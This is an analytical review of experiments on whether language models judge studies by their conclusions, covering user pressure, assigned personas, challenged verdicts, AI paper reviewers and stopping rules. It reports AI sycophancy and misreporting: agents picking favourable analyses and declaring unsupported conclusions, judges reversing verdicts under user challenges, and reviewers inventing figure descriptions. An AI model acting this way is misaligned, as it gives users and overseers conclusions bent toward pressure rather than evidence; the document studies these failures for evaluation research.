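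Cheon's experiment differs from a conclusion swap because the user offers an opinion, not a study. But it does show that when a user's pressure conflicts with a model's prior, the model sometimes sticks with its prior.

### Sound beliefs and unsound ones

Only a well-founded prior belief can justify extra doubt about a study that contradicts it, so it would help to know whether only such beliefs affect models' judgement. The experiments cover quite different kinds of belief.

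| Experiment | Source of the model's belief | Is the belief well founded? |
|---|---|---|
| Zahraei and colleagues, claims and essays | Training against misinformation and harmful content | Mostly, for misinformation; stereotypes also involve moral judgement |
| Zahraei and colleagues, invented person | Documents added by the researchers | There is no fact to be right about |
| Mo and colleagues | General knowledge of medicine and objects | Yes, except that made-up words carry no belief |
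| Sadhu and colleagues | The model's own last answer | Sometimes |
| Chauhan | Textbook physics | Yes in the real world, no in the altered one |
| Cheon | Scientific consensus | Yes |

None of them compares a sound belief with an unsound one of the same strength on the same task. The case of the invented person comes closest, because it shows that a false belief can change a rating. Even there, a model that has read a thousand documents praising someone has some reason to think well of him.

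Zahraei and colleagues also had models rate sentences that were identical except for the social group they named, and found differences that no sound belief could explain. Gemma 2 9B rated "Black people should be allowed to own property" 7 out of 7 but rated the same sentence about white people 1, with the explanation that it "perpetuates racism". The researchers traced such differences to safety training data. One widely used collection contained 42 examples that taught models to refuse claims of white superiority and none that taught them to refuse claims of Black superiority. A model trained on such data can learn to react to the words "white people" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

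A model might react the same way to a study's conclusion. It could mark down a trial because the result resembles claims that developers trained the model to reject, even if the result is correct and the trial was well run. This seems most likely for politically sensitive subjects and for findings that sound like medical misinformation, such as a real but rare side effect of a vaccine. To detect this, a researcher would need to include true but suspicious-sounding findings among the twins and use newer models. Most of the judges in the persuasion experiment were small, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024.

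## When the result disappoints the user or an assigned side

A user's wishes can affect how a model reads a study even when the model has no view on the subject. Researchers can measure this by keeping the results the same and changing only what the user asks for or which side the prompt assigns the model. Most experiments of this kind record what a model concludes from data, so they provide only indirect evidence of how it rates the methods.

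### Asking for the worst or the best in the same results

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, asked a model to explain four invented sets of results. One set contained a genuine effect. In another, text length was a confound, a separate factor that explained the apparent effect. The other two were null results, one from a study with plenty of data and one from a study with far too little (24 cases instead of 120).

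They paired each set with four requests: to give a balanced description, to be completely honest, to look only for weaknesses, and to make the strongest case that the findings mattered. The model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times, giving 480 responses, and an LLM judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the model's conclusion was wrong.

| Results | Balanced description | Complete honesty | Strongest positive case | Only weaknesses |
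|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, enough data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, too little data | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When asked to look only for weaknesses, the model cast unwarranted doubt on the genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. It cited the sample size and the suspiciously similar effects across different kinds of task, among other reasons. These are criticisms of methods, so the experiment comes fairly close to testing whether a user's request can change how a model rates a study's methods. The sample size was the same when the user asked for a balanced description, yet none of those 30 responses reached the wrong conclusion.

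We can infer little from the 97% about milder pressure, though, because the user told the model to focus "exclusively on weaknesses" and to give the results no benefit of the doubt. A city official who hopes to extend a rent programme isn't asking for a one-sided answer. Some of the complaints may also have been fair, since a study can find a real effect and still have weak methods.

When the null result came from too little data, the request for a positive case strangely led most responses to an error that went against the user's wishes. They correctly declined to claim an effect, but they treated the result as good evidence that there was none, which so small a study can't provide. Perhaps a confident null was the most important-sounding finding the data seemed to allow.

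These two combinations produced only 59 of the 88 errors, not nearly all of them, as Balani and Panda write. Another 21 came from looking for weaknesses in the null result with too little data.

The model never misread the confounded effect, even though it was asked for a positive case 30 times. Only that request was a real test, because a request for weaknesses encourages the critical reading, which was correct here. The summary may have made the correct reading easy, since it seems to have marked every part of the apparent effect as failing a check for text length. But the genuine effect had passed the same check, and the request for weaknesses still led the model to misread it.

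The judge also labelled responses in which only the tone had changed. For the null result with enough data, asking for a positive case never changed the conclusion but shifted the tone in 90% of responses. The tone figures are less reliable, because the judge was supposed to use the tone label only when the conclusion was correct, but it gave 29 of the 30 harsh reports on the genuine effect both that label and the label for a wrong conclusion.

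Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested. They also used only one summary for each pattern of results, so another study with a real effect might give a very different percentage.

### Are the most accurate models the easiest to sway?

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) used a milder prompt and had the models analyse the data themselves. The data were five years of simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end, the merger had raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care. It had no effect in the other three departments, so the average across all six was about 4.17%. The effects built up slowly, so a sound analysis that pools every department and month gives only about 2%.

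Fourteen models received the data with one of three prompts. The neutral one began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the second, the user wanted to show that hospitals did raise prices, and in the third, that they didn't. Allen and Peterson repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, and collected 2,160 responses in all.

The stronger models generally reported larger effects when the user wanted an increase and smaller ones when the user wanted none, with estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 falling sharply towards zero in the second case. Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability can trade off, because the models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the most easily swayed. They suggest that a capable model finds more ways to analyse the data and infers more from the user's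 wording.

Their scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself. They measure how far a model gives way in each department with a ratio:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

Suppose one model's estimate of the effect is far too high at 20%, and the model lowers it to 18% when the user wants no increase. Its compliance is 0.10. Another model starts with a reasonable estimate of 2% and lowers it to 0.5%, for a compliance of 0.75. The first model moved further, by 2 percentage points against 1.5, but appears far more stable because its initial estimate was so much too high.

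The problem is worse for departments with no true effect. A model that correctly puts the effect on cancer care near zero might report 0.1% under the neutral prompt and 0% under pressure, and that tiny change would count as giving in completely to the pressure.

The accuracy score has a different flaw. It is based on the average error across the six departments, and when a model gives only one overall figure, Allen and Peterson apply it to all of them. If a model always reports the same effect of c percent, for any c from 0 to 7, its average error is:

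[(8 − c) + (10 − c) + (7 − c) + c + c + c] / 6 = 25/6 ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The c cancels out, so a model that always reports "no effect" gets the same accuracy score as one that correctly finds a pooled effect of 2%. In the note to the published formula, the true value is instead the 4.17% average for every department. Under that definition, "no effect" gets the same score as a perfect answer for each department.

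Allen and Peterson also gave each response up to nine points for its methods and results. The leading models scored highest under the neutral prompt and lost the most under pressure, which fits the trade-off but could also have happened because they had the most points to lose. The evidence for the trade-off is a plot of 14 models, with no correlation reported. The relabelled data had the same statistical structure, so the study can't show whether the pattern would hold with different effects.

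The evidence is much better for the claim that several leading models gave smaller estimates to a user who wanted no increase than for the claim that more accurate models are easier to sway. A researcher could test the second claim by measuring the shift in percentage points and scoring accuracy on a separate set of problems.

It is also unclear how much the models' calculations changed. If a response concluded there was "no effect", Allen and Peterson recorded its estimate as zero. A model could have calculated 1.8% under both prompts but described it as an increase under one and as no significant effect under the other. The recorded estimate would then fall from 1.8% to zero, although only the verdict had changed.

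### Steady estimates, movable verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues measured coding agents' estimates and verdicts separately. They asked two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human research teams had already investigated this question with the same data. Each agent analysed the data 20 times under each of three prompts, and in every run it planned the analysis, wrote the code and stated a conclusion.

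The ordinary prompt stated no view. Another described the agent as a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies". The last told it to try different defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, which amounts to a request for specification search. The table shows how many of the 20 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

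| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| Assigned belief | 5 | 4 |
| Select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The assigned belief changed which countries and control variables the agents used, but their average estimates hardly moved. Human teams' estimates had shifted slightly toward their beliefs. Teams opposed to immigration found an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views. The agents' averages went from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the assigned belief. The evidence on verdicts is less conclusive because there were only 20 runs per prompt. Claude Code's rise from 2 to 5 runs out of 20 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a small fall to a rise of almost 40 percentage points.

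The instruction to select supporting results changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates. The average share of estimates in a run that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error, while the share of runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%. Someone who read only the conclusions could therefore have thought the data were different.

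Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Code specified in advance what results would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. It declared support in none of those 11 runs. When asked for supporting results, it included such a rule in only eight plans, and it declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without one.

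Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, however. Eighteen runs declared support and at most 12 of them lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule declared support too. Writing down a rule evidently did little good when the agent was free to ignore it later. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the ordinary prompt. In one run, Claude Code acknowledged that the conclusion depended on how it summarised the estimates, then chose a looser standard than its own main analysis required.

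Claude Code was following an instruction, so the 90% figure doesn't measure a spontaneous tendency to please. Codex received the same instruction and mostly didn't change its verdict, which suggests such compliance isn't inevitable. The results come from one research question and two agents, and neither agent rated the methods of somebody else's study.

### When the prompt assigns a side

Several researchers have given models a complete identity, or persona, rather than only a belief. One example is the gun-control experiment by Dash and colleagues (2025), *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. Pate and colleagues cite it as evidence that personas can bias models in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning. They also cite a similar finding by Cho and colleagues (2025), who gave models an occupation and a goal.

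Giving a model a persona can also affect how it scores research. Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play supporters and opponents of rival schools of sociology while scoring the titles and abstracts of 1,490 articles from 1 to 4. When playing a supporter, the model scored that school's articles only slightly higher than it did with no role, but when playing an opponent, it sometimes scored them substantially lower.

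Some of that harshness may have had nothing to do with the article's school. When Thelwall and colleagues told the model to oppose the rival school as well as support its own, the scores for its own school's articles also fell. Being told to oppose something may make the model stricter in general. Another possible reason is that many articles were in the wrong group. In a manual check of 200, only 66% belonged to the intended school. These grouping errors may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

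A second experiment used 3,940 articles, better matched to their schools, and milder prompts that described a belief without naming the school. Models prompted as opponents were told only that they attached "less value" to the other belief, but they still gave the lowest average score in seven of ten groups of articles. The largest effect came from models told that science can measure social facts objectively, which gave lower scores to research based on people's own interpretations of their lives. In two groups, research on class and on the economic roots of gender inequality, models prompted to support the rival school were no harsher than models prompted to support the articles' own school.

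Thelwall and colleagues found no written review that gave the article's school as the reason for a low score. Someone who read a single review would have had little chance of noticing the bias.

This doesn't mean that the model has the same bias when nobody assigns it a side. A prompt such as "you oppose this school" specifies the kind of answer to produce. Following it well requires predicting how an opponent would score the article, and an accurate prediction will be biased if real opponents are. The experiment therefore measures partly how accurately the model can predict each side's scores and partly how closely it follows instructions. GPT-4o mini gave the two schools similar scores in most pairs in the first experiment when it had no role. Thelwall and colleagues accordingly say they have not shown an existing bias in ChatGPT.

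Pate and colleagues tested more directly how models behave without a persona. They repeated on models four political experiments in which cues about parties or requests to be accurate had changed people's opinions. In one of the original experiments, people moved towards their party's position on an energy law after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation.

The models' opinions followed a different pattern from people's. Pate and colleagues compared the two using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings of the experimental conditions are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough to be included for all four experiments, and their average scores were between 0.17 and 0.24. Adding demographic personas in one of the experiments didn't make the models match people either, so personas don't reliably produce human-like reasoning.

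A model could have a strong bias of its own and still rank the conditions differently from people, so a poor match with people isn't evidence that the models were fair. Models also have no party affiliation to justify, so the cue that moved people may have had no effect on them. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that has been given no side will show the human agreement gap.

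Role experiments are still useful for predicting how a model will behave when an organisation assigns it a role. If a housing charity sets up a model as "an analyst who supports our mission", the model's ratings of the rent study might well resemble those of Thelwall's partisans.

### Challenging a verdict afterwards

Users can also reveal what they want after the model has answered. An author might object to a low rating, or an official might say that an expert disagrees. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, respond to such objections. The judges chose the better of two chatbot answers for each of 100 requests, then received a challenge that cast doubt on the choice, claimed that experts disagreed, or argued for one of the answers.

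When Dutta and Moharir repeated the original question, the judges changed 2 of 200 choices. A neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when a challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, the judges reversed 49% of their choices, and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from the answer people preferred. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the choices they were likely to reverse, because it was always at least 70 out of 100.

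In a second test, the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of which the judge had chosen. The judges reversed 19.4% of their choices, but were no more likely to end up with the favoured answer than after a neutral request. The published rates imply that they reversed their choice about 21% of the time when the challenge supported it and 18% of the time when the challenge opposed it. This looks more like a general tendency to switch than deference to the user. The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first test, where every challenge opposed the judge's choice.

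The two judges are old models, and newer ones vary a good deal. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged eleven more recent models on 240 short moral dilemmas and compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the challenge. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge with no opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points respectively. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case. A test that uses only one kind of pressure could therefore rank the models misleadingly.

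The effects were also much larger on questions where a model's answers were already divided. The stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on those questions than on ones the model always answered the same way. If judgements of research work similarly, a user's objection would have its largest effect on borderline questions, such as whether a known weakness is serious. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model reworked its calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

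The closest evidence on research comes from *When AI reviews science* (2026), in which an AI reviewer received confident replies to its criticisms but no new evidence. It raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), reviewers changed their overall score in 29.7% of reviews after the authors replied, usually by half a point. The AI reviewer changed its scores much more often, although it had less reason to, since authors' replies in ordinary peer review often contain real information.

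A model can give way to an author without applying a double standard to conclusions. If it raises its rating of the rent study by a point whenever the author objects, whether the study found that crime fell or rose, it is too easily persuaded but treats both results alike. To find a double standard, a researcher would have to send the same reply, with no new evidence or argument, in defence of both versions and see whether the model gives way more often for one of them.

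## Models as paper reviewers: significant results, null results and missed flaws

Human reviewers can score the same methods lower when the result is null. A model reviewer might do the same, even without a bias on the topic or a user to agree with. There is little direct evidence on whether models do this, and it is old. Newer studies suggest that many model reviewers' scores barely change with a study's quality, which is a more basic problem.

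### Coffee and walking speed

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote two abstracts about whether coffee affects how fast people walk. In both invented studies, researchers randomly assigned people to drink coffee or avoid it, then tracked their walking by phone. One study had 342 participants and a p-value of 0.05001, just short of significance. The other had 212 participants and a p-value of 0.04999. Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 which abstract a conference should accept. It chose the one with the significant result in all three responses.

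The two p-values are nearly identical, and the larger study would normally give the more precise estimate, so this choice is hard to defend as a judgement of quality. But Liu and Shah had told GPT-4 to accept the paper with "the stronger results", meaning the greater scientific contribution, and to use no other criterion. In one response, GPT-4 noted that the p-values were very close and that the larger study might have more power, but set both points aside because of that criterion. It never rated the methods. Their test also used only one constructed pair, in which the sample size changed along with the result, so it is far from a clean conclusion swap.

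GPT-4 handled a null result sensibly in another pair of abstracts, both describing coffee studies with 1,332 participants and a p-value of 0.35. One abstract reported no evidence of an effect, and the other claimed to have "definitely proved" that there was none. GPT-4 preferred the careful abstract every time. Liu and Shah describe the interpretation as the only difference, but the careful abstract also mentioned that the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which may have influenced GPT-4's choice.

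A less famous pair from the same paper comes closer to a conclusion swap. To find out whether master's and PhD students write differently, the invented researchers train a program to tell the two groups' writing apart. They conclude that the styles differ if the program beats chance, and that they don't if it fails to. The second half of this rule is wrong, because a poor program could miss a real difference. The program is right 80% of the time in one version and 50% in the other, which is no better than guessing. The rest of the method is identical.

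GPT-4 pointed out the faulty rule in all nine of its responses to the 50% version but in only three of nine to the 80% version, all three when Liu and Shah showed it the paper a few sentences at a time. Human reviewers also found more errors in a manuscript when its result was null. The GPT-4 comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the conclusion of the 50% version depends on the faulty half of the rule, while the 80% version never uses that half. A flaw that damages both versions equally, such as a mistake in the random assignment, would make a better test.

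GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence on unwelcome findings comes from *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), whose updated version used GPT-5.5 to review 100 machine-learning papers written by people. The model gave low scores to papers about limitations, such as risk and fairness, even after several rounds of revision, though human judges considered those papers valuable. A model that gives lower scores to unwelcome findings might also do so for null results. But these papers differed from the others in subject and much else, so their findings may not explain the low scores. An unwelcome finding also need not be a null result, since a study showing that a model is unfair can report a large and highly significant effect.

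*Review Arcade* (2026) offers mild evidence that model reviewers don't strongly favor impressive results. In the study, a model rewrote papers through ten rounds of model reviews and edits. When the instructions forbade major changes to the content, average scores rose, with 36% of papers gaining and 22% losing. Allowing freer rewriting had a similar effect, which surprised the researchers, who had expected invented results to raise scores a lot. However, a model that is free to invent better results won't necessarily do so.

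### Do scores respond to flaws?

An agreement gap of zero means little if the reviewer ignores methods. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested for this by having GPT-4o mini damage the reasoning of 133 accepted papers on AI, which produced 391 damaged copies. Some turned a correlation into a cause, some added a claim that no experiment supported, and some changed a result so that it no longer fitted the conclusion. One edit lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. Another 540 copies contained only harmless changes, such as British spelling or tables moved to the end.

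Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each copy with the review of the original by the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. They tested twelve reviewing set-ups, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 as well as systems trained on real reviews. In all twelve, the damage changed none of the three measures significantly more than the harmless edits did.

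This is a null result, so the size of the effect matters. Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between the effects of damaging and harmless edits by the usual variation after harmless ones. The highest figure for any real system was 0.13. An artificial reviewer they built to mention every flaw and lower its score reached 1.70, so the method could have detected a proper response.

The damaged copies averaged fewer than three edits per paper, and human reviewers might well miss many of them too. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, although they agreed with one another only weakly. The copies with weakened results are also relevant to the coffee example, because a reviewer that rewarded strong results for their own sake should have scored them lower. However, they made up only about a third of the damaged copies, so a modest effect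 might not show up in the pooled scores.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) audited two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and left the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could catch the errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures.

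Pixtral and Qwen did best on invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline" with a p-value of 0.08 added. Given only the text, Pixtral caught 67% of these and Qwen 28%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence stating that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show that it rises. This is a serious problem for experiments that reverse a study's conclusion, because a model that misses such a contradiction may not have identified which way the result went, and then the result can hardly affect its rating of the methods. Researchers should therefore ask the model what the study found after collecting its rating.

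The models also gave rejected and accepted papers similar scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to the clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to the borderline ones and 6.8 to the clearly accepted ones. When the models received only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for all three groups. Adding the figures raised the scores and lowered the detection rate. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model hadn't received.

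Both models were much weaker than the best available in 2026. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether each review caught them, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them.

Newer models seem to take in more of a paper without scoring it much more sensibly. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5.5 review 60 recent papers. One version of each paper had five wrong numbers in its text that contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of this version quoted a wrong number, but the average score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A review counted if a wrong number appeared in its summary, list of weaknesses or questions, so some reviews may have repeated an error without identifying it as one.

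In their most drastic test, Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, but no model's average score fell by as much as 10 points. This made their main comparison inconclusive under a threshold they had set in advance. Because the scores moved so little, even a small agreement gap could matter. A gap of 3 points out of 100 would be at least as large as the penalty these models gave for five wrong numbers.

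A model might do better when asked about methods alone than when asked for an overall score. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) asked models about methods alone. It reconstructed experiment plans from prominent machine-learning papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The flaw typically changed about 2% of a plan's roughly 1,050 words. In a fifth of the 1,858 pairs, for example, the flawed plan changed a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which caused the result.

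Each model compared every pair of plans in both orders and got credit only if it chose the sound plan both times, which random guessing would achieve for 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice in about 66% of individual comparisons but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, the sound plan had usually come first.

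Models did worse when they rated each version separately, as they would in a conclusion-swap test. When Opus 5 scored single plans from 0 to 100, it gave the sound plan the higher score in 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, and no other model did better. Guessing would give 50%. These figures probably understate how well models judge methods in general, because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. The researchers also estimate from human checks that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

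The models often identified the flaw in their explanations and then excused it. Some treated a practice as valid because it was common. Others mistook detail for rigour, and one excused a small leak of information because the flawed plan had "explicitly disclosed" it. Accuracy rose when the researchers told models that one of the plans was flawed, so at least some failures came from how the models weighed problems rather than from a lack of knowledge. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models trained on a mostly positive literature may learn too little about what flawed work looks like, but this is still untested.

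### Sounding confident

Model reviewers respond more reliably to tone. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a more confident style and in a more cautious one, and told it to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a paper as accepted if its rating was above 4.5.

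| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious | Average scores, confident and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
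| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

All six models gave higher scores to the confident versions. How often this changed a decision depended largely on how close a model's usual scores were to the threshold of 4.5. Claude's average scores for the two versions were on either side of the threshold, so a shift of 0.4 points moved many papers across it. Gemma's shift was slightly larger, but its scores were so high that it accepted nearly every paper anyway.

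A second pair of rewrites acts as a control. The two versions differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native English, and none of the six models significantly preferred either one. Claude still accepted 7.5% of these papers only in the native style and 8.5% only in the non-native style. Some changes of decision are therefore noise, but noise can't explain the gap between 21.0% and 2.8% for the first pair.

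The effect comes more from lower scores for cautious wording than from higher scores for confident wording. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, such as "appears to", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested.

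"The method appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", so a reviewer may reasonably see a smaller contribution, which could justify a lower overall score. But the weaker claim wouldn't explain why the reviews also became more positive about the methodology of the confident versions, since the methods had not changed.

Researchers tend to hedge more about null results, so a model that rates the null version of a study lower may be reacting to the wording rather than the result.

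A researcher can separate the two by writing every study in four versions, combining each result with each tone. Suppose a model gives these average methods ratings to invented versions of the rent-support study:

| | Confident wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Significant fall in crime | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| No significant effect | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Researchers usually report significant results confidently and null results cautiously. Comparing reports written this way would show a gap of 0.7 points (6.4 versus 5.7). When the tone is the same, whether confident or cautious, the result changes the score by only 0.3 points, so the other 0.4 comes from the wording. Wording could also distort comparisons that reverse the direction of an effect, if researchers hedge more about surprising findings than expected ones.

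### When human reviewers may use models

In practice, a human reviewer often decides the verdict, even when a model helps. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment comparing two policies on reviewers' use of models. The strict policy banned all use, while the permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

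Kim and colleagues started with 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to permissive reviewing. They randomly moved 1,686 to the strict policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, were 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%.

The permissive papers could also have some strict reviewers, which blurs this comparison. A second comparison avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the strict policy and 912 to the permissive policy, then compared the two groups' scores for the same paper, using the 940 papers that had reviewers from both. The scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, with a 95% range from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive policy were somewhat longer.

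The experiment measures the effect of allowing reviewers to use a model, which is weaker than the effect of using one. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, and so did some of those under the ban. Both policies also prohibited reviewers from letting a model judge the paper for them. Although 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to some forbidden use, the near-zero effect mostly concerns help with reading and wording, and doesn't show that a model's own verdict would match a person's.

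The experiment also can't show how models affect the way reviewers treat results they dislike. The comparisons don't separate papers with null results from the rest, or account for what each reviewer hoped to find. If models made reviewers harsher on null results and kinder to significant ones, the average score could stay the same. The spread of scores was almost identical under the two policies, so large opposite shifts across many papers are unlikely, but the spread could miss a shift limited to null results, which are probably rare at a conference that mostly rewards new methods. If 5% of the 940 papers had null results, that would be only 47 papers, and the margin of error for them would be about 0.3 points instead of 0.07. To test for this effect, a conference would need to label papers by their results before seeing the scores, then check whether permission to use models changes the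 scores of null papers more than those of the others.

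## When a model analysing data decides to stop

An analyst, unlike a reviewer, has to decide when a study is finished, which is also a judgement of method. Suppose a model analyses the rent-support data, finds that crime fell and writes up the result. If crime had risen, the same model might have rechecked the police records, left out some unusual cases or asked for more data. Any of these steps could be sensible, but a model that takes them only after an unwelcome result is applying two standards, even if it never rates anyone's methods. A reader would have trouble noticing, because the only sign would be fewer checks in the report on the welcome result.

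### People stop sooner when they like the answer

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) timed how long people took to accept a medical result. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some believed that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone watched the same thing. When no change meant bad news, participants waited longer, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

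Expectations may explain part of the delay. Most people assume they are healthy, so when green means healthy, someone whose strip hasn't turned green has some reason to think it needs more time.

In another of their experiments, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student and could stop once they had judged his intelligence. Decision Science News notes that those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something good.

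Researchers may do the same with their own data. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* says that political scientists and others recode variables when a finding contradicts their hypothesis, but it offers this as a remark about the profession and does not measure it.

### Five looks at the same study

Stopping early also changes how often a study finds an effect that isn't there. If the rent policy does nothing, the planned single analysis of 200 people has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after every 40 people, and stopping as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, raises that chance to about 14%.

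If each of the five tests used different people, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The actual figure is lower because each test includes everyone from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. Testing ten times, once after every 20 people, gives about 19%. Researchers who want to test five times can keep the overall rate at 5% if they plan the tests in advance and require a p-value below about 0.016 each time.

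An analyst who hopes for one answer might check the results up to five times, stopping early only if they support that answer. The table shows how often three kinds of analyst would report an effect if the policy had none.

| When the analyst stops | False reports that crime fell | False reports that crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| After all 200 people | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| At the first significant result, in either direction | 7.1% | 7.1% |
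| Early only if crime fell significantly, otherwise after 200 people | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The analyst in the last row reports a false benefit almost three times as often as a false harm. Yet this analyst's total error rate is 9.6%, lower than the 14% for the impartial analyst who stops at any significant result. Researchers therefore can't detect a double standard in stopping from the total error rate, and have to count false benefits and false harms separately.

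A model with a fixed data file can't recruit more people, but it can keep trying new analyses, which also raises the chance of a false alarm. The exact rate is harder to calculate because it depends on how many analyses the model would have tried and how much they overlap.

### Research teams with views on immigration

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines whether researchers' politics affected their estimates. It reanalyses the experiment in which human teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using results from 158 researchers in 71 teams. The researchers had stated their views on immigration law before they began, and together they estimated 1,253 statistical models.

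The average estimates differed only slightly, at 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The extremes differed more. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between the two groups' averages at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. About two-thirds of the gap came from combinations of five choices about how to design the analysis.

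Every team started by reproducing a published null result. Borjas and Breznau suggest that teams with strong views then put effort into extending that analysis in ways that gave the answer they favoured. If so, those teams treated the null result as a reason to continue. But this is an interpretation of the final estimates, and the study has no record of why any team stopped when it did.

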